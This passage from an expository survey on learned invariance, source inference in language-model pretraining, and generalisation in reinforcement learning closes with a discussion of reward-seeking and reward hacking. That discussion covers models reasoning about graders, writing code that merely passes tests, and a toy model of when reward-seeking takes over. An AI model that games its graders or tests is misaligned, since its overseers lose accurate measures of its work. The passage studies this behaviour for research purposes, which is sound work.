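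The last term measures the volume of the peak. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss (including the weight penalty) curves in every direction around θ*. In a direction with curvature h, the width of the peak is proportional to 1/√h. The determinant |H| is the product of the curvatures, so when it is smaller, the peak has a larger volume and more of the nearby weight settings fit the data about equally well.

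To see why this term favors a symmetry, consider two images, one of which is a rotated version of the other. Let J₁ be the list of slopes that shows how the network's output for the first image changes with each weight, and J₂ the corresponding list for the second. For a network with one output, and with the noise and the prior both set to a variance of 1, Immer and colleagues show that the determinant in their approximation is

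1 + a + b + (1 − cos² ψ)ab

where a and b are the squared lengths of J₁ and J₂, and ψ is the angle between them.

Suppose a = b = 10. If the two lists are at right angles, the outputs depend on the weights in unrelated ways and the determinant is 121. In an exactly invariant network, the two lists are identical, so ψ is zero and the determinant is 21. The volume for the invariant network is therefore √(121/21) ≈ 2.4 times as large. With eight rotated copies, the same calculation gives determinants of 11⁸ and 81, so the volume is about 1,600 times as large. To fit all eight copies, the invariant network has to meet only one condition on its weights instead of eight.

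A larger r can therefore improve the objective even when the fit stays the same. If r becomes so large that 6s and 9s get mixed up, the first term falls and r stops growing. The calculation assumes that the lengths of the lists don't change with r, which may not be exactly true in a real network.

### Results and costs

H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a trillion entries. Immer and colleagues approximate each layer's part of H using two much smaller matrices, which in this example have a million entries each. They call the complete method LILA. On variants of MNIST that were rotated, shifted or scaled, LILA recovered the right type and amount of invariance without validation data. The table shows test accuracies.

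| Data | Network | No learned invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rotated MNIST | Fully connected | 93.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Fully rotated Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 77.6% | 77.8% | 87.4% |
| Fully rotated CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 85.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% |

LILA's advantage over Augerino is clearest on the harder datasets. On fully rotated CIFAR-10, LILA needed a tenth of the data to match the network without learned invariance. But it doesn't always find the transformation the researchers intended. On scaled CIFAR-10 photographs, it sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of changes of size. The comparison leaves out hand-tuned augmentation, so it doesn't show whether LILA improves on what an experienced engineer would choose.

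LILA is much slower than ordinary training. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, one pass of ordinary training took 0.16 seconds. Averaging over 11 transformed copies of each image, which Augerino also requires, raised this to 1.9 seconds. Each update of LILA's invariance parameters took another 34.5 seconds, or 14.4 with a cruder approximation to H. Immer and colleagues think a more efficient program could narrow the gap.

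Schwöbel and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation because it applies the marginal likelihood only to the last layer. On rotated MNIST, it learned to ignore almost all rotations and reached 99.0% accuracy, against 94.3% for the original network. But training all the layers together failed because the earlier layers produced nearly the same features for every training image of a given digit, whatever its angle, so making the last layer invariant had little benefit. The ordinary training loss has the same limitation, since adding a constraint doesn't improve the loss of a network that already fits the data. Alternating between training the last layer and the earlier layers solved the problem for digits, but the method still failed on CIFAR-10.

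Another option is to replace the marginal likelihood with a lower bound that is easier to compute. *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk, 2022) does this for networks with one hidden layer. On fully rotated digits, the network learned a rotation range of ±179°, starting from almost zero.

### One digit with a missing pose

All of these methods give the network a parameter for rotation, so someone still has to suspect that rotation matters. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask whether an ordinary network can learn the symmetry by itself. They make eight copies of every MNIST digit, rotated in steps of 45°, and train on all of them except the upright copies of one digit, such as 5. If the network has learned that rotating a digit doesn't change which digit it is, it should recognise an upright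 5.

They tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and learns which to combine), making each of the ten digits the incomplete one in turn. Accuracy on new images was close to training accuracy for poses that the networks had seen for that digit, but much lower for the missing pose in all three networks.

More training didn't help. Even after more than 1,000 epochs, Perin and Deny saw no sign of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The low accuracy is understandable because no upright 5 appears in training, so the network's answer for one doesn't affect the loss. Every upright digit in the training set has some other label, so a network could even learn that upright digits are never 5s.

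Adding more angles gradually raised accuracy on the missing pose, and with enough angles the networks recognised it. This could mean that they had learned the symmetry, or only that the neighbouring poses had become almost identical to the missing one.

### The kernel theory

Perin and Deny's theory supports the second explanation. It uses the fact that an extremely wide network, trained in the standard way, behaves like kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a kernel k(x, x′). The network's architecture determines the kernel, which stays fixed during training.

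The simplest case has two digits, A and B, each shown at N angles, with labels +1 for A and −1 for B. We list the images alternately around the circle as A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on, and write their similarities in a matrix K. If the images are evenly spaced, the similarity between two of them depends only on how many places apart they are. K is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front.

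The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the circle, from a constant to the fastest possible alternation. Each eigenvalue λ shows how strong the corresponding wave is in the kernel. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are themselves the fastest wave, whose eigenvalue is λ_N. This makes the error on a missing image easy to calculate. For kernel regression in general, the error on a left-out example i is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where y is the list of all the labels. Since y is an eigenvector, K⁻¹y is just y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal to the average of 1/λ. The size of the error is therefore

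error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ)

The prediction has the correct sign when this ratio is below 1.

Suppose each digit appears at only two angles, upright and upside down. Suppose also that every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, b to the other image of the same digit, and a to each image of the other digit. The similarity matrix then has eigenvalues 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. The last belongs to the fastest wave.

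| Similarity to the other digit, a | Similarity to the same digit turned over, b | Error | Prediction for a missing image labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | +0.47 |

In the first row, an upside-down digit looks more like the other digit than like its upright version, and the prediction is wrong. Perin and Deny suggest this can happen with real digits, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

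The ratio is small when the two classes are far apart, which increases λ_N, and when the poses are close together, which makes some of the other eigenvalues very small and so increases the average of 1/λ. Neither condition requires the network to represent rotation as such. If an image's neighbours on the circle resemble it closely enough, the network can interpolate between them, as it would for any other smooth curve of images. This also explains why accuracy rises gradually with the number of angles.

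This need not conflict with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found. A rule that ignores rotation is simple to describe, but the networks in these experiments tend to learn functions that change little between nearby images, and two rotated copies of a digit can be far apart in pixel space.

### How far the theory reaches

Real digits aren't evenly spaced around a circle, so Perin and Deny average the entries along each diagonal of K to make it circulant. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, but for fully connected networks the formula closely followed the exact kernel error over many pairs of digits. With ten digits and 13 images of each, the formula also roughly predicted how a trained network's accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles.

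The theory also applies to networks with the right symmetry built in. Some convolutional networks end by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image, so shifting the image (with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other) doesn't change the output. All shifted copies of an image then have the same similarity to one another, some eigenvalues are zero, and the error on a missing position is zero. A convolutional network with an ordinary fully connected last layer lacks this guarantee, and Perin and Deny found that it generalised poorly to missing positions.

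Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that the architecture doesn't already contain. The evidence is strong for rotated MNIST, where networks of ordinary width also failed. It is weaker for networks in general, because the theory covers only those whose kernel stays fixed during training, and many practical networks change their features considerably. Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that networks would succeed with other starting weights, more layers or datasets such as ImageNet.

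### Full augmentation and built-in symmetry

Networks do much better when the training set contains every transformed version of every image. Perin and Deny cite two results from 2024, by Gerken and Kessel for infinitely wide networks and by Nordenfors and Flinth for finite ones. Both show that the average output of many networks trained on such data is equivariant, even on inputs unlike the training data. (Invariance is the special case where the output doesn't change at all.)

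The reason is easiest to see for rotations by 90°, which only move pixels around. In a fully connected network, a random set of starting weights is exactly as likely as the same set with the pixels' weights rearranged to match the rotation. If the training set contains every image in all four orientations, rotating all the images leaves the set unchanged. Training from the rearranged weights therefore produces the same network as training from the original weights, except with its input rotated. Averaged over all starting weights, the network's output is then the same for all four orientations of an image.

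This argument fails in the missing-pose test, because a training set without upright 5s changes when we rotate it. It also doesn't apply to individual networks in the ensemble. Perin and Deny cite 2023 work by Moskalev and colleagues, who found that augmentation alone doesn't give a network genuine equivariance, since the symmetry may not hold outside the training distribution.

Engineers therefore still have to use augmentation, build the symmetry into the network, or do both. Benton and colleagues compared these options on a chemistry task in which a network predicts the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital from the positions of its atoms. Moving or turning the whole molecule doesn't change this energy. The table shows the average error in thousandths of an electronvolt.

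| Network | No augmentation | Augerino | Random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 52.7 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Built-in symmetry under shifts | 34.2 | 33.2 | 30.2 |

Building in only the shifts reduced the error more than augmenting with both shifts and rotations, and combining the two methods reduced it most. Augerino recovered most of the benefit of augmentation in the first network but only a quarter of it in the second.

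*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) tested whether larger training runs could make built-in symmetry unnecessary, using transformers that predict how rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant networks needed less data, but the non-equivariant networks closed that gap when trained with data augmentation for enough epochs. At every compute budget tested, however, the equivariant networks did better.

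A more encouraging result for learned symmetry comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns as stable states of connected neurons. *Implicit Bias and Invariance* (2025) uses one neuron for each possible edge of a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). Renumbering the points can give a different pattern of edges but essentially the same graph. The set of all patterns produced this way is called the graph's orbit, and for a graph with ten points it can contain up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, patterns. The paper shows that a network can learn to store the whole orbit from a small random sample of it.

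With ten points, the network has 45 neurons (one for each edge), 990 connections between them and 45 thresholds. If the numbering of the points doesn't matter, a connection can depend only on whether its two edges share a point, and every threshold must be the same, so the symmetry reduces the 1,035 parameters to three. Gradient descent on the paper's objective tends towards solutions with small weights, and these solutions approach the symmetric ones as the sample grows. This setting is much more favourable than the missing-pose test, because the sample is random and doesn't systematically leave out part of the orbit.

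## Language models trained on mixed text: whether the context restores the source

The networks in the image experiments classify each picture separately, so their only evidence about a picture's source is the picture itself. A language model has more evidence, because in pretraining, the first stage of its training, it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it in the document. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss over text from millions of sources.

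### The text reveals its source

This is still ERM on pooled data, but the predictor with the lowest pooled loss is

P(next | text) = Σ P(e | text) × P(next | text, e)

where the sum runs over the sources e. It averages the predictions that suit each source, weighting each by the probability that the text comes from that source.

Suppose half the sports articles in the pool are British and half are American, and that "a football is" continues with "round" 95% of the time in the British ones and 5% of the time in the American ones. With no clue to the source, the best prediction for "round" is 50%. If the article already contains ten words that are each twice as common in British writing as in American, and we treat those words as independent, the odds that it is British are 1,024 to 1, and the best prediction rises to 94.9%. A model can therefore lower its loss on the pooled data by working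 out where a text comes from. Shuffling the documents doesn't remove this information, because each document stays in one piece.

Not knowing the source also adds very little to an ideal predictor's loss. With K equally common sources, the predictor gives each document at least 1/K of the probability that the document's own source gives it, so its total loss on the document is at most log K higher than if it knew the source. For a million sources, this limit is 13.8 nats, or about 0.014 per token in a 1,000-token document. Most of the increase tends to fall on the opening words.

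A single image can also reveal its source, for example through a scanner's mark on an X-ray, but often it doesn't. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), extra examples from the same environment help only when one input is not enough to identify that environment. Identifying it takes more examples when the environments are more alike.

### Context as environment

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, argue that a language model's context does the job of an environment label and describes the environment in more detail. They tested the idea on images with a method called in-context risk minimisation (ICRM):

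1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of images from it.
2. Have a transformer classify each image, with the earlier images (but not their labels) as context.
3. Update the network to lower the average loss over the sequence.
4. In a new environment, classify the images as they arrive, again with the earlier ones as context.

"Context is Environment" proves that, without context, the ideal in-context risk minimization (ICRM) predictor matches the ordinary pooled predictor on the inputs that training covers. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of the best predictor for the current environment, provided the context eventually reveals what matters about that environment.

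The table shows average accuracy in new environments. In the last column, the training sequences mixed images from all the environments.

| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 images | Mixed sequences, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (characters by different writers) | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from different hospitals) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
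| Tiny ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The FEMNIST results fit the argument well. Seeing more of a writer's characters raised accuracy by nine points, and most of this gain disappeared when the training sequences mixed the writers. The large gain on Camelyon17 must have another cause, since it appeared without any context and with mixed sequences. The transformer alone doesn't explain the gain either, because the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features.

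### Adapting to a source is not invariance

A predictor that adapts to each environment can still rely on a shortcut. In the river regression, the best weight on the gauge is s/(s + 1), so a model that adapts to a valley with s = 9 gives the gauge a weight of 9/10.

Suppose a model trained on many valleys with working gauges has learned to set its weights from unlabelled readings. In those valleys, the difference between the gauge and the rainfall has variance s + 1, so the model can estimate s by subtracting 1. In the valley with s = 1 and a faulty gauge, that variance is 101, so the model estimates s as 100 and puts almost all its weight on the faulty gauge. Its error is 98, compared with 69.5 for the pooled predictor and 1 for the rainfall alone. Estimating s from the rainfall's variance instead would give an error of about 25. Both estimates work in training, so the training loss doesn't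 determine which one the model learns.

Gupta and colleagues reply that a relation can become invariant once the context counts as an input. In the river example, one formula in X1, X2 and s gives the best prediction in every valley with a working gauge. They compare this to smoking, which doesn't always cause cancer but has a more stable effect once we include diet, genes and the number of cigarettes. They acknowledge that the adapted predictor isn't invariant over the original inputs, and that shrinking an environment to a single smoker makes invariance trivial. They also warn that a model may adapt to harmful correlations that predict well in some environments. For instance, a language model that recognises a conspiracy forum can lower its loss by predicting the forum's claims.

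### Source labels in pretraining

If text already reveals its source, attaching the source as a label should change little. Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary training on the same number of tokens gave 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but labels also helped at three other model sizes and on two other datasets.

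Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same score. The benefit therefore came from grouping documents by source, which is what an environment label does. But the labels didn't lower the average loss on unlabelled text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 13.3 with labels in training and 13.2 without. On unlabelled text, the ideal predictor is the same weighted average whether or not training included labels, so labels can only change how quickly a model approaches it or what it learns on the way.

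*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pretraining but broad labels for quality, topic and format did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tested finer labels in *Beyond URLs*. With either web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Using both labels gave no lasting extra benefit. Unlike the random strings in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a full address can also summarise the page and reveal some of its words.

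Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues showed this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They built 32 grammars by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Half the training sequences carried a label that revealed some or all of these choices. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

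| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

After five symbols, the activations of the models with detailed labels revealed almost nothing about the grammar, while the model without labels had already begun to identify it. So ordinary pooled training teaches a model to infer the source, and giving the source in labels removes part of the incentive to do so.

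### Relying on reliable sources

Recognising a source is more useful if a model also learns how far to rely on it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn this by giving famous people random aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with separate statements of whom each alias stood for. Every statement that agreed with the answers began with the same random string, and every statement that contradicted them began with a different one.

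In a second stage, the model was trained only on statements about new aliases. When the researchers asked about these aliases, its answers reflected the statements with the reliable string more than the others. The second stage contained no questions, so its loss did not reward this difference. The effect was small, but it held over 20 repetitions and grew with model size.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the coherent gradients hypothesis. Training on small batches tends to favour parameters at which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. If the gradients from a reliable statement and the matching answers are aligned, learning the statement also improves the answers. They found this alignment, and the effect faded as batches grew. But accuracy also fell overall with larger batches, so the cause is uncertain. In one test, a string the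 model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A model can also use the source as a shortcut. When each string correctly indicated reliability for 95% of the aliases, the model relied more on false statements with the reliable string than on true statements with the unreliable one.

### Sentence patterns and longer inputs

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a shortcut in which a model follows a sentence's grammatical pattern over its meaning. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have the same sequence of parts of speech.

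Researchers fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a film's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern but only 40% to 51% with a pattern from another type. Accuracy with the usual pattern was still 90% to 93% when key words were replaced with their antonyms, but it fell to 13% to 24% with random words in the same pattern. The largest model was no less dependent on the pattern than the smallest.

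This experiment made the shortcut hard to avoid by keeping the wording vague. Each sentence conveyed little more than that two things were related, so the pattern was one of the few clues to whether the model should name a country or a genre. The results show that models use such a clue when it is informative, but not that they generally rely on it over meaning.

The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. Shaib and colleagues replaced words in the instructions with synonyms on a test that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% with familiar instruction patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 33% with both. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the unfamiliar patterns were ones the model had already failed on and would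 likely fail on again with synonyms, whatever the reason. They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they don't know whether those models trained on the dataset. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All the models they tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the study doesn't establish how common this shortcut is now.

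A model may also fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a transformer that has learned to add two three-digit binary numbers without error but may still fail on four digits. There are only 64 pairs of three-digit numbers, so the network can memorise every sum. A network that has learned to carry digits has the same training loss, because the two solutions differ only on longer numbers, an environment that training left out.

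The example concerns a transformer trained only on short sums, and Lopez-Paz does not report testing it on 2026 models. A model that writes out each carry is doing a different task from one that must produce the sum at once. Lopez-Paz cites a 2024 result by Ahuja and Mansouri showing that training on such intermediate steps can, under suitable conditions, rule out many of the wrong solutions. Failures by small networks on longer sums are therefore poor evidence about what the newest models can do.

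### Likelihood and truth

In *Against All Likelihood* (December 2026), Lopez-Paz argues that predicting text is the wrong goal, even when done perfectly. High likelihood, meaning a high probability given by the model to a statement, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the statement to be true.

A statement can be true without being likely. People win lotteries and get rare diseases, but a model that favours likely text will rank more ordinary claims higher. This argument is weaker when the model has good evidence in its context. A particular person is unlikely to have won the lottery, but that changes if the context includes the organisers' announcement naming that person as the winner.

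Likelihood is also not enough to establish that a claim is true. If the training text repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model that has learned the text well will say Berlin. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a claim by whether it holds across independent sources, such as newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias, and would dismiss a claim made in the largest source if every other source contradicts it.

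Suppose one website has 91 pages that say Berlin, and nine other sites have one page each that says Paris. Berlin has 91% of the pages but only 10% of the sites. Neither answer is invariant, since neither appears on all ten sites. Counting by site favors Paris because it gives each site equal weight, like the pooled loss that averages over environments instead of examples. It also requires the sites to be independent, since nine sites that copied the same mistake would outweigh a correct one.

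Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether next-token training favours truth when correct solutions appear no more often than wrong ones. Small transformers were trained on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Comparing the probabilities of the two solutions directly would be misleading, because a model that only copied the frequencies in the data could seem to favour the truth. If an error could take ten forms and the model couldn't predict which one occurred, it would give 50% to the correct solution and only 5% to each wrong one. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution's probability with the total for all the possible wrong ones, so that such a model would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

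With random errors, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters and below 50% for smaller models, partly because the smaller models spread probability over solutions that never occurred. When the errors consistently followed one false rule for each type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and slightly closer to 50% among solutions of equal length. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, making the choice of error predictable lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%.

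These results support Lopez-Paz on the main point. Training can favour a correct rule over unrelated mistakes, much as networks learned correctly labelled digits before randomly labelled ones, but a consistent falsehood can be just as easy to learn. In one exception, a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

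### Testing invariance when the model answers

Lopez-Paz doesn't propose to replace likelihood in pretraining, where it remains a good way to acquire fluency and broad knowledge. The proposal is to test invariance afterwards:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of those perspectives.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
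4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. This procedure changes the prompt, unlike self-consistency, an existing method that samples many answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote.

IRM relied only on labels, while a language model can also write out its reasoning. If the model identifies a waterbird because there is water in the picture, its reasoning may reveal the shortcut. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

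Lopez-Paz presents the procedure as a sketch, without experiments, and describes several limits. The perspectives all come from one model, so they can't expose an error that is repeated throughout its training set. Finding such an error would require other models, outside documents or real-world experiments. If there are too many perspectives, what they have in common may also be too vague to be useful. In the Berlin example, the procedure could work only if pretraining had preserved the disagreement between the sites, so that some prompts still produced "Paris".

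### Whether varied text is enough

The main counterargument, which Lopez-Paz also discusses, is that a large enough training set would contain every correlation in every environment. A shortcut that works in one source would fail in others, so the model would have to learn when it applies. Networks trained with plain averaging learned the spirals once there were 1,024 environments, and text comes from far more sources than that. In text, the context also supplies much of the information about the source that pooling removes from isolated images. Higuchi and colleagues' unlabelled model learned to identify its source from a few symbols, and in real pretraining, source labels reduced the amount of data needed but didn't lower the loss.

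This is a good reply to the charge that pooling blends all sources into one compromise, but it is less convincing about truth, because a model that predicts each source well also has to predict that source's mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested their model trained with labels by putting different web addresses in front of the same common-sense questions. It answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The questions and the model's parameters were the same, so after the 4chan address the model must have got some questions wrong that it was able to answer correctly. It had learned something useful but didn't always use it, as with the birds in Waterbirds.

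More text would help expose a falsehood that conflicts with the model's other predictions. If Berlin were the capital of France, articles about embassies and elections would read differently. Krestnikov's isolated problems leave out most such connections, so the results may understate how well varied text exposes a false claim. But next-token loss rewards the model for reproducing the claim wherever a source repeats it. Pressure to give the correct answer regardless of source has to come from something other than this loss, such as a test at inference time or reinforcement learning after pretraining.

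## Reinforcement learning on many levels and tasks: what more environments reward

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, on rewards instead of correct answers. The agent acts, a program scores the outcome, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. With several environments, such as the levels of a game, engineers usually maximise the average reward across them, so this is pooled training too. Games are convenient for studying the effect of adding environments, because a program can generate as many new levels as needed.

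### More levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) took advantage of this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CoinRun, the platform game that Parascandolo and colleagues later used for imitation learning. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on the training levels, and a gap remained even with 16,000. Agents trained on a new level in every episode did best.

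The same group later built Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels. Agents overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Similarly, plain averaging found the mechanism in the spirals once there were enough environments. Learning to jump over a pit helps in every level with a pit, unlike a memorised route, which helps in only one level.

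But extra levels expose a shortcut only if it fails in some of them. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Running right and going for the coin earn the same reward in every such level, so training on a million more of them would not give the agent a reason to learn one over the other.

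### Which goal survives a sequence of tasks

A maze experiment shows what agents do when training leaves the goal ambiguous in this way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small convolutional networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The agent gained 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each episode used a new maze, so the agents could not succeed by memorising routes. But "go to the cross" and "go to the red object" earned the same reward in every maze.

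The 12 possible goals combined three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

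Nothing in the training objective determines how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, which is more than we would expect if the agent wandered at random.

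Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, as earlier work on convolutional networks would suggest. An agent trained on one goal object and then on another still tended to approach objects that shared a feature with the first, even if the second lacked that feature.

The effect was different when the two goals had a feature in common. Suppose an agent learns to reach a red cross and then trains on a red ring. It already goes to red objects, so it earns rewards in the second stage without learning much about rings. In the experiments, the shared feature became more influential and the new one remained weaker than it would have been otherwise, which Brown and Young connect to gradient starvation. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore leave an agent with quite different preferences.

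Training history therefore affects the agents' preferences predictably. Brown and Young could predict the preferences well using a model with a few variables that follow gradient ascent on a simplified version of the training. They fitted the model to a larger collection of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, and it also worked for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

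These are small agents with at most two stages of training. Language models go through more stages and may be able to tell which one they are in. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that the outcome of mixing objectives depends partly on whether the model can tell. If a model can distinguish the environments, it can learn a separate behaviour for each instead of one behaviour for all of them.

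### A toy model of reward-seeking

In the mazes, the ambiguity was between colour and shape. A language model that trains on thousands of coding, mathematics and research tasks can also work out how the grader, the program or model that assigns the reward, will score its answer.

*Physics of RL* (2026) calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about how to achieve reward and then acts accordingly. Reward-hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a model that could cheat by writing code that merely passes the tests. If it decides not to because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. A simple game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a grader,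 so it is not a reward-seeker.

A model can earn high rewards without ever reasoning about them. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training situation. The toy model in *Physics of RL* asks when reward-seeking wins anyway. In environment i, the expected reward is

R_i = p_i a_i + (1 − p_i) b_i

where p_i is the probability that the model reasons about reward, a_i is its average reward when it does, and b_i is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls a_i the reward-seeking skill and b_i the local skill, since b_i consists of habits that may not work elsewhere.

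We can write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where gradient ascent adjusts z. In a single environment, the slope of the reward with respect to z is p(1 − p)(a − b), so reward-seeking becomes more common as long as a is larger than b. But if the model rarely reasons about reward, p is close to zero and so is the slope. Meanwhile, the local skill gets nearly all the practice. Either skill can eventually reach the maximum reward, so b may catch up with a before p has changed much.

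Transfer between environments changes this race. If reasoning about the grader in one coding task makes the model more likely to do so in other tasks, the updates from those tasks add up. With n identical environments and full transfer, p grows at a rate of about np²(a − b) while it is small, so 1/p falls at a rate of about n(a − b).

For example, suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.5, and the local skill steadily closes that advantage over 8 units of training time. The advantage averages 0.25, so 1/p falls by about 2n in total. If p starts at 1%, 1/p starts at 100.

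| Number of environments | 1/p when the gap closes | Probability of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 20 | 5% |
| 50 | close to 0 | reward-seeking takes over |

The calculation is only approximate once p stops being small, but it shows why the change can be abrupt. Going from one environment to ten has almost no effect, while going from 40 to 50 changes the outcome. *Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. If p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, this number rises from about 50 to about 500. Plotted against the starting value of p on logarithmic axes, the critical diversity is therefore close to a straight line, and the post's simulations show the same pattern.

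The argument holds only if reward-seeking transfers better than the local skills do. In this example, if the local skills also transferred fully, they would improve n times as fast and the gap would close in 1/n of the time. The two effects would cancel, and the number of environments would make no difference.

Reward-seeking can overtake the local skill even without an initial advantage, if the model gets better at reward-seeking quickly enough. *Physics of RL* calls this a learnability gap. For example, a model that reasons about the grader might try more kinds of solution and find a good one sooner, even if its first guesses about the grader are poor.

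The post also simulated up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again increased with diversity, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

But the post describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic. It treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one skill doesn't improve the other. A reader objected in the comments that reasoning about reward takes effort and may be of little use without the local skill. If a model still has to know how to write the program, thinking about the grader first could be wasted effort. The post in effect answers this with a variant in which local skills also help the reward-seeking answers. Reward-seeking wins more easily there because it benefits from both kinds of practice.

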